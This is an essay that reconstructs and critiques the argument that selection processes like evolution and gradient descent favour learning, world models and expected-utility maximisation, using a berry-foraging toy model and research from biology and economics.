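# Why agency and intelligence are selected for

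## What the argument claims and what it has to show

Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its numerical weights in small steps to reduce a measured error. Like natural selection, it is a selection process, meaning that it keeps or strengthens variants that score better on some measure. This measure, called the selection criterion, is reproductive success for an animal and the training loss or reward for a network.

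Some philosophers of biology, and more recently some AI safety researchers, think that selection processes tend to produce agents. An agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause. On this view, intelligence is an advantage because a system that learns enough about its surroundings can pursue nearby, useful goals even when it faces a challenge that nothing prepared it for. In its strongest form, the argument is that selection tends to produce a particular kind of agent, the expected-utility maximiser of economics and decision theory. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and a maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility.

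The argument has no canonical statement. Its parts come from different people, some of whom doubt the rest of it, so the following six steps are a reconstruction:

1. Environments pose challenges that no stored response covers.
2. A system that learns its circumstances and chooses by consequences meets those challenges better.
3. The gain exceeds the cost.
4. The selection process can reach such systems from where it starts.
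5. The systems pursue proxy goals, ends such as food that differ from the selection criterion but have usually served it.
6. Their choices approximate expected-utility maximisation.

How much of this list must be shown depends on the claim. The claim that selection favours learning requires only half of step 2, because a system can learn what to do without learning what will happen. The claim that selection favours a world model (internal information from which a system can predict the results of its possible actions) requires both halves. The claim that selection favours expected-utility maximisation requires all of step 2 and also step 6. A bee that learns which flowers hold nectar is evidence for the claim about learning, but leaves the other two open.

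### A forager and two berries

Suppose a forager is born in a place with two kinds of berry, red and blue. In half of all birthplaces, red berries are food and blue ones cause illness. In the other half, the reverse is true. The forager can't tell which kind of place it is in by sight, smell or inherited instinct. An edible berry gives it 1 unit of energy and a bad one takes away 1. Leaves are safe everywhere but give only 0.2. The forager eats 100 meals in its life.

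The simplest design is a fixed policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations that stays the same whatever the system experiences during its life. A forager with the fixed policy "eat red" gains 100 units in half of the birthplaces and loses 100 in the other half, so it averages zero. "Eat leaves" gains 20 everywhere and is the best fixed policy available. A forager that tries red once, and switches to blue if it falls ill, gains 100 in the first half and 98 in the second, an average of 99. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible performance on the same task. Perfect play here would earn 100, so regret is 1 for the learner, 80 for the leaf-eater and 100 for the red-eater.

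These numbers make the argument look stronger than it is. The argument fails if the story changes slightly, and most of its steps amount to claims that such changes rarely or never occur in the real world.

### Why a stored response might not be enough

The oldest part of the argument is the link between mind and a complicated world. In *Naturalism and teleology*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (1996) called this the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent cope with complicated surroundings. He finds earlier versions of it in the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer and the American pragmatist John Dewey. As a review in Times Higher Education pointed out, the thesis does not depend on any particular theory of how cognition works. It therefore bears on the early steps of the argument and hardly at all on the last one.

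The psychologist Michael Tomasello similarly argues that nature cannot prepare organisms for every contingency, so some organisms work as feedback control systems that pursue a goal, decide how best to pursue it in the current situation, and monitor whether the action is working. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he describes four types of agency among the ancestors of humans. Early vertebrates had goal-directed agency, early mammals added intentional agency, early apes added rational agency, and early humans added shared agency. He writes in the book that the ecological challenges behind agency all involve "one or another form of unpredictability in the environment" (quoted in Spinuzzi, 2023).

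Even a thermostat uses feedback control, but Tomasello's animals go further because they make informed decisions. Other writers require more of an agent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out a mathematical research programme on AI, starts from an agent that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans. Evidence that evolution produced agents in Tomasello's more modest sense is not yet evidence that it produced agents of this more sophisticated kind.

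Unpredictability alone is not enough for the argument, either. Nearly every organism responds to its surroundings, and many of these responses need no learning. Sterelny (2001), in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, mentions bacteria that cannot live with oxygen and that use magnetosomes, tiny magnetic bodies, to detect the direction of oxygen-free water. These bacteria follow a fixed policy based on a good cue. If red berries were edible wherever the soil was pale, the inherited rule "red on pale soil, blue on dark" would earn the forager the full 100, and the learner would do worse.

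Some organisms do without the cue as well. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, call this a blanket strategy. A poisonous animal has its defence, and spends resources on it, whether or not predators are about. The leaf-eater's strategy is similar.

So step 1 has to show more than complexity. The best action must vary, the variation must matter for the selection criterion, and no cue that an inherited rule could use may reveal the best action. Whether these conditions hold depends partly on the animal. A species that can digest both berries does not need to tell them apart, however complicated its forest, and Turner and colleagues accordingly locate complexity in how the outcomes of actions differ with conditions. Godfrey-Smith also moved in this direction. Two decades later, in *Complexity revisited*, he still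 saw value in the thesis but thought he had been wrong to align it with externalism, which explains features of organisms by features of their environments. He credits Sterelny with that criticism.

Sterelny also expects stored responses to keep failing, because predators, prey and competitors are hostile and evolve in response to one another. He argues that people who deny that intelligent behaviour needs a world model take their examples from dealings with the inanimate world, which is indifferent. On his account, this hostility is the main cause of the shift from detecting conditions to representing the world. In the berry case, a harmful plant might evolve fruit that looks like the edible kind, and then any inherited rule about colour would fail. The argument is good but incomplete, because hostility also favours thick shells and poison, which need no representation.

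### What learning costs, and whether selection gets there

Sensing and learning take a lot of energy. Turner and colleagues cite the blowfly, whose retina alone uses 8% of its energy. They model a jellyfish that can either swim hard all the time or flee only when it senses a predator. The sensing jellyfish does better if the energy it saves by resting in safety outweighs its losses from predators it misses plus the energy needed to maintain its sensor. This jellyfish does not learn. Its genes set how strong a touch makes it flee, so it still follows a fixed policy. For a learner to do better, the benefits of learning would have to outweigh the same kinds of losses and energy use, plus the harm from mistakes it makes while learning.

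A system that works in many circumstances gives up skills that a specialist could have had from the start, much as a circuit built for one calculation can be smaller and faster than a program that has to handle any. The flexible system makes up for this only if it can learn from experience and adapt quickly to its circumstances. Suppose the forager needs *k* bad meals before it switches berries, so its average is 100 − *k*. If its learning machinery uses *c* units over a lifetime, it beats the leaf-eater only when *k* + *c* is less than 80. With one bad meal, it does better as long as *c* is below 79, but with ninety it does worse even if *c* is zero.

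A design can also fail to appear even if it would be a net benefit, because selection acts only on existing variants and the first version of a useful organ is usually bad. A new sensor, for example, is probably unreliable. In a model by Turner and colleagues, information use starts to evolve only if the animal's processing compensates by trading one kind of error for another, for instance by fleeing at faint cues and accepting many false alarms.

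The argument needs what Sterelny calls a robust process explanation, which shows that an outcome would have come about even if the particular events that led to it had gone differently. An actual sequence explanation traces those events. Sterelny's example is the peppered moth. If industrial pollution explains the dark moths, then a dark population would have evolved even if other mutations had arrived at other times. But he adds that moth lineages with different inherited machinery for development respond to new predation through behaviour, toxins or mimicry instead.

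Clever animals show that selection can reach agency from some starting points, but the claim that selection tends to produce agents is about many starting points, including ones from which a shell or a toxin was easier to reach. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith has a related worry about picturing cognitive evolution as a ladder, since evolution branches, though he takes seriously the possibility that a few important inventions fall into a natural order.

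Even if agents evolve, the steps so far don't settle what they pursue. The forager is selected for producing offspring, but it pursues energy, or more plausibly sweetness and the absence of nausea. Step 5 has to explain why selection would produce proxy goals like these instead of a direct aim to reproduce. The answer also affects how much the rest of the argument is worth, because maximising sweetness very competently harms an agent wherever the sweetest thing is poisonous.

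### Designs that compete with the maximiser

Suppose the argument so far is correct, and selection favours foragers that end up eating the right berry. Several designs could achieve this. One uses habits, which are learned links from situations to actions that the system follows without considering the outcome. Another uses heuristics, rules of thumb that each cover some situations. A third is a coalition of subagents, parts with their own goals that jointly determine what the whole system does. The example in the table is a forager that has been happily eating red berries and then sees a companion fall ill from them.

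| Design | Why the forager eats red | What it does after the companion falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Ancestors that ate red on pale soil did well | Carries on |
| Habits | Red has tasted good, so the sight of red triggers eating | Carries on until its own bad meals weaken the link |
| Collection of heuristics | "Eat what others eat" and "avoid whatever came before illness" both permit red | Changes course if one of its rules covers the case |
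| Coalition of subagents | A part that seeks food and a part that avoids illness both accept red | Depends on how much sway each part has |
| Expected-utility maximiser | Red has the highest probability-weighted value | Lowers its estimate that red is safe and compares the options again |

Until the companion falls ill, all five foragers behave alike. The "try red, switch if ill" forager that averaged 99 could have been acting only from habit. A high score on the selection criterion is therefore weak evidence about which design produced it, and the designs behave differently mainly in situations that are new to the system.

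One design may also develop into another. Some AI alignment researchers describe motivation as a set of "shards", drives that particular contexts activate. In *ricraz's Shortform*, Richard Ngo complains that advocates of shards are so determined to rebut the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignore the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. His example is ordinary care for other people's welfare, which can become highly consequentialist and utilitarian. If he is right, a coalition could develop into a maximiser, but the fact that this can happen in some humans doesn't show that selection generally favours it.

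Sterelny's objection goes deeper, to my mind the deepest of those on offer so far.

 

An intentional agent is one whose behaviour is explained by both its beliefs and its preferences. Sterelny argues that writers on evolution have tacitly assumed that the two come together. An animal could have belief-like representations of its world and still run on a simple hierarchy of drives: flee if there is a predator, otherwise drink if thirsty, otherwise eat. Such a forager might know which berries are edible and where they ripen first without ever weighing one good against another. It would have a world model but nothing much like a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome and which a maximiser needs. Sterelny therefore asks, "what use is a utility function?" He offers some answers, but he calls them speculative and is not confident that they are right.

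### Choosing as if, and computing

Step 6 is about a system's choices and leaves open how the system makes them. An as-if maximiser is a system whose choices fit a utility function, whether or not it represents or computes one. A forager that computes expected utility, and gives red a 90% chance of being edible, values red at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, blue at −0.8 and leaves at 0.2, so it eats red. A forager with a strong habit of eating red makes the same choice without doing this calculation.

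In his variant of the environmental complexity thesis, the neuroscientist Anil Seth draws this kind of distinction between behavioural and mechanistic descriptions. He argues that complexity at either level can support well-adapted responses to a variable environment. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an essay about reasoners that are part of the world they model, illustrates the distinction with chess. A very successful player may play much like someone who consults all possible chess players and weights their moves by past performance, but the player isn't following that rule, even approximately.

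It is also easy to act as if maximising a utility function. The leaf-eater does so without learning or predicting anything, because its choices fit a utility function that ranks leaves highest. Step 6 becomes informative only if we limit what the utilities can be about (energy or offspring, for example) or test the choices further. The usual test is coherence, which requires choices to satisfy consistency axioms, so that the agent making them can't be exploited for a sure loss. The leaf-eater would pass this test too, and whether selection enforces coherence is a separate dispute.

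Since 2021, some alignment researchers have tried to answer these questions with selection theorems, which are results about what structure or behaviour a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. They want to find out what kind of thing the goals and world models of evolved or trained agents are, instead of assuming a utility function at the outset. Many existing results show only that, for any strategy without a certain property, another strategy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Concluding that selection will find the better strategy requires a further assumption, which is step 4 of the argument.

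The argument also has to say what "approximate" means. Wyeth's essay *We are confused about agency* compares agency with biological life, which takes many forms and uses many mechanisms, though these tend to solve common problems in similar ways and under the same hard limits. Wyeth thinks expected-utility maximisation works quite well for ideal agents but does not expect a very clean theory for bounded ones, which have limited memory and computing power. A critic in the comments objected that a theory of bounded agents should converge to the ideal theory as the bounds loosen. Wyeth replied that this constrains what a clean theory could look like but doesn't show that one exists. Animals and neural networks are bounded, so step 6 needs a measure of how far they fall short of the ideal. Regret is one candidate, but it is lenient, since a forager with only a habit of going for berries comes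 within one unit of perfect play.

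## When learning during a lifetime beats fixed behaviour

The forager in the berry example needed only one bad meal to learn which berry was safe. Real feedback is noisier, and animals can spend much of their lives learning. Since at least the 1980s, evolutionary ecologists have modelled when learning is worth the time.

The standard answer comes from the behavioural ecologist David Stephens (1991), who looked at how predictable events are over an animal's life. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his conclusion that learning has the advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. If red berries are good in every generation, an animal can inherit a taste for red, and a learner spends time and effort discovering what it could have inherited. If the good berry changes from one meal to the next, experience is out of date before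 the animal can use it. Learning is favoured when the good berry changes between generations but stays the same long enough for an animal to use what it has learned. The same reasoning applies when the good berry differs between places and young animals settle far from where their parents lived.

Most researchers accept some version of this, and Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) tested one version on fruit flies in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*. But the definition of "change" differs markedly between models, as Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, so researchers agree less than they seem to.

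### A forager with 100 days

Suppose a forager feeds for 100 days. A day on the right berry gives it one day's food, and a day on the wrong one gives it nothing. (The wrong berry no longer causes illness, so mistakes are cheaper than before.)

A learner spends its first 10 days sampling and is right half the time, so it gets 5 days' food. For the other 90 days it is right 95% of the time and gets 85.5 days' food. Growing and running its brain uses 10 days' food, which leaves 5 + 85.5 − 10 = 80.5 days' food.

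A forager with a fixed taste for red pays none of this. It earns 100 times the probability that red is the right berry, so the learner does better only if the fixed taste is right less than 80.5% of the time. A rather poor instinct can therefore beat a good learner. For example, an inherited taste that misleads one forager in six still earns about 83. (The comparison uses averages, which is fair only if bad luck doesn't strike the whole population at once.)

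The break-even point depends on how long the forager lives. Suppose the learner's brain uses a tenth of a day's food every day and the sampling period stays at 10 days. In a 20-day life, learning beats a fixed taste only if the fixed taste is right less than 62.5% of the time. In a 50-day life the threshold is 76%, and it never exceeds 85%, however long the forager lives.

Now suppose the good berry switches every 10 days. The learner finishes sampling just as the berry switches again, so it never stops sampling. It is right half the time, as a fixed taste for red would be, but it nets 50 − 10 = 40 while the fixed taste nets 50. This assumes the forager can't anticipate the switches, since otherwise an inherited ten-day clock could beat both. If the learner notices each switch immediately and samples afresh, it does better than the fixed taste once switches are more than about 13 days apart.

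Better judgement doesn't necessarily help when conditions fluctuate. *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* describes cases in which the agents that best predict the effects of their actions in the current environment lose to less accurate competitors. The accurate agents adapt too closely to the present and fail to track the long-term average. This is a problem for step 2 of the argument, because these agents are good at choosing actions by their consequences.

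### Letting the learning period evolve

The forager example uses invented numbers and a fixed learning period. Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, let the learning period evolve. They simulated populations of 1,000 animals, each with a ten-node neural network that predicted the quality of food from a cue such as colour. Each animal lived for 500 timesteps. It could spend the first part of its life learning, without gaining energy, and at every later step it chose one of five food items. Learning adjusted only four of the network's connections, in proportion to the gap between predicted and actual quality. The rest of the network changed only by mutation. From time to time, the researchers changed which cues went with good food.

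When the shift was large and came every generation, animals that could not learn did no better than choosing at random, which captured about 41% of the energy in the best item on offer. When the shift was small and came once in 100 generations, evolution alone kept their inherited tastes up to date, so they chose practically as well as learners. They also gained more energy over their lives than learners, because they spent no time learning.

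The evolved learning periods fit this. The period settled at a median of about 17 steps when changes came every generation, but learning often disappeared when changes were small and rare. Learning was also less likely to evolve in animals that lived only 50 steps, for which each step of learning took 2% of their lives.

Two of the results cast doubt on the claim that selection finds learning wherever it would be useful. First, learning doesn't help a network with random connections, so the learning period may shrink to zero before the network is good enough to benefit. To prevent this, Kozielska and Weissing gave every animal 20 learning steps for the first 10,000 generations. Their simulations are therefore better evidence that selection maintains learning than that it produces learning in the first place, although in some runs learning vanished and later evolved again. Second, learning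 evolved less easily when only a narrow range of cues signalled good food. They had expected stronger selection for learning in this case, because mistakes would do more harm. They suggest that most random samples turned up worthless food and so gave little information about where the good food was.

### Too many challenges to inherit

Selection can favour learning even if the correct response to each challenge never changes, whereas in Stephens's account it has to change between generations. Dridi and Lehmann (2015) show in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* that there may be too many challenges for an animal to inherit all the responses.

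In their model, an animal meets *N* kinds of challenge and has room to store *m* responses. It can inherit a response, which is then always correct, or leave the slot free and fill it from experience. Let *U*, *L* and *C* be the average payoffs from guessing, from a learned response and from the correct response. Suppose everyone in the population inherits all *m* responses, and a mutant appears that gives up one of them to free a slot for learning. The mutant spreads if

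*P* × [*N* − (*m* − 1)] × (*L* − *U*) > *C* − *U*

The right-hand side is what the mutant loses on the challenge it no longer handles by instinct. The left-hand side is what it gains across all the challenges it can now learn about. *P* is the probability of meeting the same challenge twice in a row, which matters because a single slot can hold only the last challenge the animal met.

*P* depends on how challenges are grouped. Dridi and Lehmann assume that challenges come in blocks, such as the foods and predators at one feeding site. If a block holds *B* challenges and the animal draws a new block with probability *γ* at each step, then *P* = (1 − *γ*)/*B* + *γ*/*N*.

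Suppose there are 1,000 challenges in blocks of 10, 20 slots, and a 50% chance of moving to a new block at each step. *P* is then about 0.05, and multiplying it by the 981 challenges without an inherited response gives about 50. The mutant spreads even if its learned responses close only a little over 2% of the gap between guessing and the correct response, so a very crude first version of learning can spread. But if all 1,000 challenges are in one block, *P* falls to 0.001 and the product to 0.98. The mutant then loses even if it learns perfectly, because it forgets each response before it needs it again.

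Given this result, step 1 doesn't have to show that the best action for a given challenge varies, or that no cue reveals it, as long as there are more cues than an animal can inherit responses to. It still has to show that the animal's life is predictable from one moment to the next.

The model may overstate the value of learning. When learned responses are nearly as good as inherited ones, it often favours animals that inherit no responses, and Dridi and Lehmann accept that such animals arguably do not exist. They infer that something prevents learning from getting close to perfect. The model may also overstate learning's value because it makes every challenge equally common in the long run. If a few dangers account for most deaths, 20 inherited responses are worth much more than the model implies.

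None of these models needs a world model inside the animal, either.

### How selection prepares for what it has never met

Selection keeps variants because of benefits they have already brought, so it is puzzling how it could prepare an animal for a challenge that none of its ancestors met. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) address a version of this puzzle in *How evolution learns to generalise*.

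The usual reply is that selection can favour an ability that helps with a new challenge, even if no earlier generation faced that challenge. If one generation has to deal with a new berry, another with a new nut and another with a new predator, a different response helps each time, but the ability to work things out helps every time. Selection can preserve that ability because of its past benefits, so later generations will have it when they face something new.

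Kozielska and Weissing's simulation contains a simple case of this. They added a small random error to each shift so that their populations would not keep revisiting a fixed set of arrangements. Animals could therefore face an arrangement that none of their ancestors had faced, and the learners coped. But every arrangement had the same shape, a single peak of good food somewhere on a circle of cues, so the learners never had to deal with two peaks.

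The reply assumes that new challenges resemble old ones in some way that a general mechanism can exploit. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested how much this matters by evolving simulated circuits of logic gates. One goal was to report whether *x* differs from *y* or *w* differs from *z*. In some runs the goal stayed fixed, and in others it switched every 20 generations, for example to whether *x* equals *y* or *w* differs from *z*, so the subgoals recurred in different combinations. Circuits from the varied runs adapted rapidly to new combinations and to goals that included one subgoal they had never encountered. But they adapted to randomly chosen new goals as slowly as circuits that had evolved under a fixed goal, or more slowly.

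The population became better at evolving, but the individual circuits did not learn during their lives, so the experiment bears on animal learning only by analogy. It is still the right kind of test, and the failure on random goals is as informative as the success.

A varied history can also fail to produce a general mechanism. Kouvaris and colleagues evolved simulated gene networks towards three target patterns from a family of eight that all used the same parts. When the target switched every two generations, the population settled on a compromise that matched none of the three. When each target lasted four million generations, the population kept only the first. Intermediate rates worked better, but the networks still produced mostly the three old targets, and no rate gave the whole family. As evolution went on, the networks' fit to past targets kept improving while their fit to unseen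 ones got worse, which machine learning researchers call overfitting.

Adding a penalty for every connection in the network fixed this. With a suitable penalty, the networks produced all eight patterns, apparently because it kept them from memorising the details of three. Too high a penalty stopped them from learning anything. In the berry example, the penalty only counted against the learner, but here it pushes selection towards the general solution.

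The foresight problem is harder when flexibility is a disadvantage in each environment on its own. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, simulated organisms that could develop differently depending on a cue, and reduced their fitness for having this ability. Each organism met only one environment, so an inflexible rival with the right trait for that environment would always do better. When the environment changed about every 4,000 generations, the population adapted to each new state and then lost its flexibility. But when the environment changed every generation, the population evolved the best possible flexible response.

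Rago and colleagues attribute this to the inefficiency of selection. Flexibility first spreads because it helps organisms get closer to the trait they currently need, and selection removes it only once they have reached that trait. If the environment changes before then, the flexibility carries over and selection refines it further. Selection for immediate benefit can therefore produce flexibility that is useful in the long run. Here too the environments had a lot in common. The best trait in all ten was the same linear function of the cue, so one inherited rule worked in all of them.

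### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, usually credited to David Wolpert and William Macready, cover the case where new challenges need not resemble old ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states the general result that no algorithm performs better than any other when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a given type. People often cite this as proof that a general-purpose learner is impossible, which would undercut the claim that intelligence helps with unforeseen challenges.

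The forager example illustrates why the result holds. We can write which berry is good on each of its 100 days as a string of 100 letters, R or B. If all 2¹⁰⁰ strings are equally likely, then whatever the forager has seen by day 10, exactly half of the strings still possible have R on day 11 and half have B. The forager therefore learns nothing about day 11 from ten days of sampling. Every way of choosing is right half the time on average, and the learner again nets 40 against the fixed taste's 50.

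Hardly any of these strings resemble an environment where an animal might live. Only 200 of the 2¹⁰⁰ have one switch or none. Mathematicians measure this kind of order by Kolmogorov complexity, which is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string. Nearly all long strings have no program much shorter than themselves, so anyone who weights all strings equally is assuming that the world is almost certainly noise.

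*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls that assumption absurd for any real situation, because our world is "massively structured". *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves that some algorithms do beat others if we give simpler patterns more weight instead. It also shows that some algorithms do very well on all structured classification problems, but these are computable only in the limit, so no animal could run one. A real learner needs a narrower inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and its success depends on whether that bias suits the problems it meets. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real-world problems share a lot of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit them well.

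This is a good answer to the claim that general learning is impossible, but it doesn't show that selection favours learning, because structure helps fixed policies too. A string of 100 Rs is as structured as a string can be, and if every generation lives through that string, the fixed taste for red earns 100 and the learner 80.5. For selection to favour learning, the environment needs patterns that are stable enough to pick up within a life, with details too changeable or too numerous to inherit. Whether most animals live in such environments is an ecological question that the theorems can't settle.

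### Rivals that keep changing the problem

A lineage might eventually inherit most of the right responses to soil and weather, but the hostile organisms in Sterelny's argument keep adapting. Biologists call the resulting arms race the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. The economist Arthur Robson has modelled it mathematically.

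*The evolution of rationality and the Red Queen* (Robson, 2003) models a repeated zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A long-lived player who knows the state of the world faces a succession of short-lived opponents who don't. Strategies are noisy and can draw on only a limited stretch of the past. Starting from any equilibrium, a player with sufficiently greater recall has an advantage. That advantage is larger when the players start with more recall, so an increase in memory raises the reward for the next increase. In the model, selection for more recall is also stronger than selection for removing a little noise.

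A simpler example shows why an arms race might favour longer memories. A squirrel buries its nuts to the left of a tree for two days, then to the right for one, and repeats. A jay steals the nuts if it guesses the side correctly. A jay that remembers only yesterday can guess correctly two-thirds of the time, while one that remembers two days is always correct. The squirrel then needs a longer pattern, and the jay needs a longer memory to predict it. But the squirrel could also choose sides at random, which requires no memory and means every jay guesses correctly only half the time. Arms races can therefore favour a fixed policy of choosing at random.

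In *Complex Evolutionary Systems and the Red Queen* (2005), Robson suggests that arms races help explain why organisms became complex and may well have driven human intelligence. The game supports this as a possible mechanism, but can't show that it explains much of what happened. Most lineages with rivals did not become especially clever.

If jays change their methods only over generations, each squirrel has a stable problem to learn, as Stephens's conditions require. But what a squirrel learns may go out of date if jays learn as fast as squirrels do, as quickly as it did for the forager whose berries switched every 10 days. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* criticises an early analysis by the biologist Harley for leaving this out and treating a population of learning competitors as a fixed, averaged environment.

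Learning can still help when rivals keep changing tactics, if agents learn something about them that changes more slowly, such as their preferences. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) models agents who learn other players' preferences in settings that keep producing new situations. These agents can apply what they have learned to situations they haven't met, which gives them a clear advantage over less sophisticated ones, even after a small penalty for the extra complexity.

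Suppose a rival chooses among ten foods. It could face 1,013 different menus of two or more foods. An agent that learns the rival's choice on each menu separately has up to 1,013 facts to learn, while an agent that learns how the rival ranks the ten foods can predict its choice from any menu. This works only if new menus contain familiar foods and the ranking doesn't change, which is the same kind of resemblance that Parter and colleagues' circuits needed. When it works, the agent gains by predicting what another animal will do, and a habit for each menu is no longer an adequate substitute.

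## Why evolution would give animals goals other than reproduction

An animal that can predict what a rival will do can presumably predict some results of its own actions too. Animals seem to want food, warmth and sex for their own sake, though the obvious goal to give an animal with this ability is surviving offspring, with those things mattering only as means. People seem to want them for their own sake too, since they know that sex can lead to children and use contraception.

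Economists have explained this with models that treat evolution as an employer and the animal as an employee. An employer who can't watch the work leaves some decisions to the employee, and designs the pay so that the employee's interests match the firm's. Unlike an ordinary employer, evolution can also shape what the employee wants. This is a metaphor, since natural selection has no knowledge or aims. Evolution "knows" that fat is nourishing in the sense that fat has nourished animals for so many generations that those with a taste for it have left more offspring than the rest. The animal knows other things that change too fast for selection to track, such as which tree is in fruit this week.

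An animal that met only a few familiar situations could rely on inherited instructions instead of wants. But Robson (2001) points out in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that the number of instructions needed grows quickly as the options increase. An animal that may face any two of 100 foods needs 4,950 instructions, one for each pair. It could instead inherit a utility function, which gives each of the 100 foods a number, and a rule to take the food with the higher number. With a little learning, it could also use these numbers to choose between two places where it has never foraged.

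### Offspring are too slow a guide

This explains why an animal would have a utility function, but not why the function would be about food rather than offspring. Robson argues that no animal has enough offspring to learn which food is best by trying each one and counting the offspring that result.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a simple example. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B reverses these probabilities. An animal tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. A gives more than B with probability 4/9, and they tie with probability 4/9, so the animal commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. After that it can expect about 1.56 offspring. An animal born with a preference for A can expect about 1.67, and doesn't have to experiment.

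Realistic differences between foods are much harder to detect. Suppose a food raises the yearly chance of a surviving child from 0.50 to 0.55. A statistician would need about 1,560 year-long trials of each food to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the foods did not differ.

An animal can act on weaker evidence than a statistician would accept, but evidence this weak helps it very little. If it tries two foods for ten years each and then picks whichever did better, then after 20 years it still picks the right one only about 59% of the time.

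Selection on tastes can easily act on the same difference. If lifespans are equal, animals with a taste for the better food have 10% more offspring. In a large asexual population, their share would grow from one in 1,000 to a half in about 73 generations. Their descendants inherit a taste selected over many thousands of lives, and it gives them feedback with every mouthful.

Fast feedback lets the animal learn things its ancestors couldn't have known. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) models this as a bandit problem, in which an individual repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Suppose an animal's number of offspring increases with the square root of the food it gets. A site that always gives 4 berries an hour then has a utility of 2. A site that gives either 9 berries or none, with equal probability, has an average utility of only 1.5,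 although it gives more berries on average. An animal that inherits this utility function can sample both sites and find out in a few days which is better for reproduction. Robson shows that a simple rule of thumb can make full use of such a utility function without any beliefs about probabilities.

Robson also proves a rough converse, that any rule that is optimal for every distribution of payoffs must behave as if it contained this utility function. This result concerns an ideal that real animals may not reach. Vromen objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other work in evolutionary theory, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different once these ideas are taken seriously.

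Robson compares utility to the scoring system in the chess computer Deep Blue. The program could search only a limited number of moves ahead, so it needed a way to score the positions it reached, for example by the pieces each side had left. Having more pieces usually helps a player win, though it isn't the goal of the game. A program that scored positions only as won or lost would have had no guidance for most of the game, and an animal that valued only offspring would have much the same problem.

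### Tastes that make up for poor judgement

An animal wouldn't have to count its offspring if it could reason from food to survival and from survival to reproduction. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) considers an animal that values reproductive success and reasons this way, but makes systematic errors when estimating its chances.

In the model, the animal can accept or reject an option, such as a meal. Its chance of success is *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. It gets a noisy signal of each probability and has to use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. The model depends on this restriction, because an animal that interpreted every signal correctly would need no tastes. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the restriction by pointing out that selection can't easily build knowledge into a brain. For example, it is easier for a mutation to make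 an animal like carrots a little more than to make it understand vitamin A.

Success has a utility of 1, failure has a utility of 0, and eating has a utility of *y* whatever happens afterwards. The animal therefore eats if its estimate of *p*, plus *y*, exceeds its estimate of *q*. Let Δ be the true difference *p* − *q*, and let *δ* be the animal's estimate of it. The value of *y* that maximises success satisfies

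E[Δ | *δ* = −*y*] = 0

In words, the animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are equally good on average, given its signals.

In one of their examples, the animal always knows *p*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. *q* is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of it is pure noise between 0 and 1. Without a taste for food, this animal succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste is *y* = 1/3, which raises its success rate to about 52.5%. Perfect judgement would raise it to 55.6%, so the taste makes up a little under half of the success rate lost to poor judgement.

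The strength of a taste therefore depends on the animal's mistakes as well as on how much the object of the taste matters for reproduction. An animal that likes sex, and knows that courtship leads to it, needs no separate taste for courtship. Only mistakes in close decisions count, because a small change in taste can't alter other decisions.

Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in 1,000 and gives the rest no warning, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but someone who wrongly believes it is safe will probably survive the first meal and not eat another. Someone who makes the same mistake about the swamp, and crosses it 1,000 times, has a 63% chance of dying there. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists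 even when someone has good reason to think a particular swamp is harmless.

Selection can also favour a utility function that changes with the options on offer. A hunter might be good at judging the dangers of a hunt but bad at judging whether he can safely miss a meal, because a famine can follow many years of plenty. If he had a strong taste for steak, he would go on hunts that he correctly thinks are too dangerous, but with a weak taste he might leave a steak that he ought to eat. He does better with a moderate taste for steak and a dislike of leaving one that is in front of him. In one numerical example, the best design gives eating a utility of 1/8 and subtracts 1/4 for refusing food that is present.

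This hunter maximises expected utility in each situation, but the utility of going without steak depends on whether a steak is on the table. In standard theory, an option he doesn't choose doesn't affect the utility of the one he does. He might even pay to stay away from a restaurant where he knows he would order the salad. So an argument for proxy goals can count against the simplest version of step 6, in which the agent has one fixed utility function.

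### Combining ancestral and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, find a role for tastes even in an animal that reasons perfectly. The animal draws the right conclusions from everything it has observed, but it doesn't know what could be learned from the history of its lineage.

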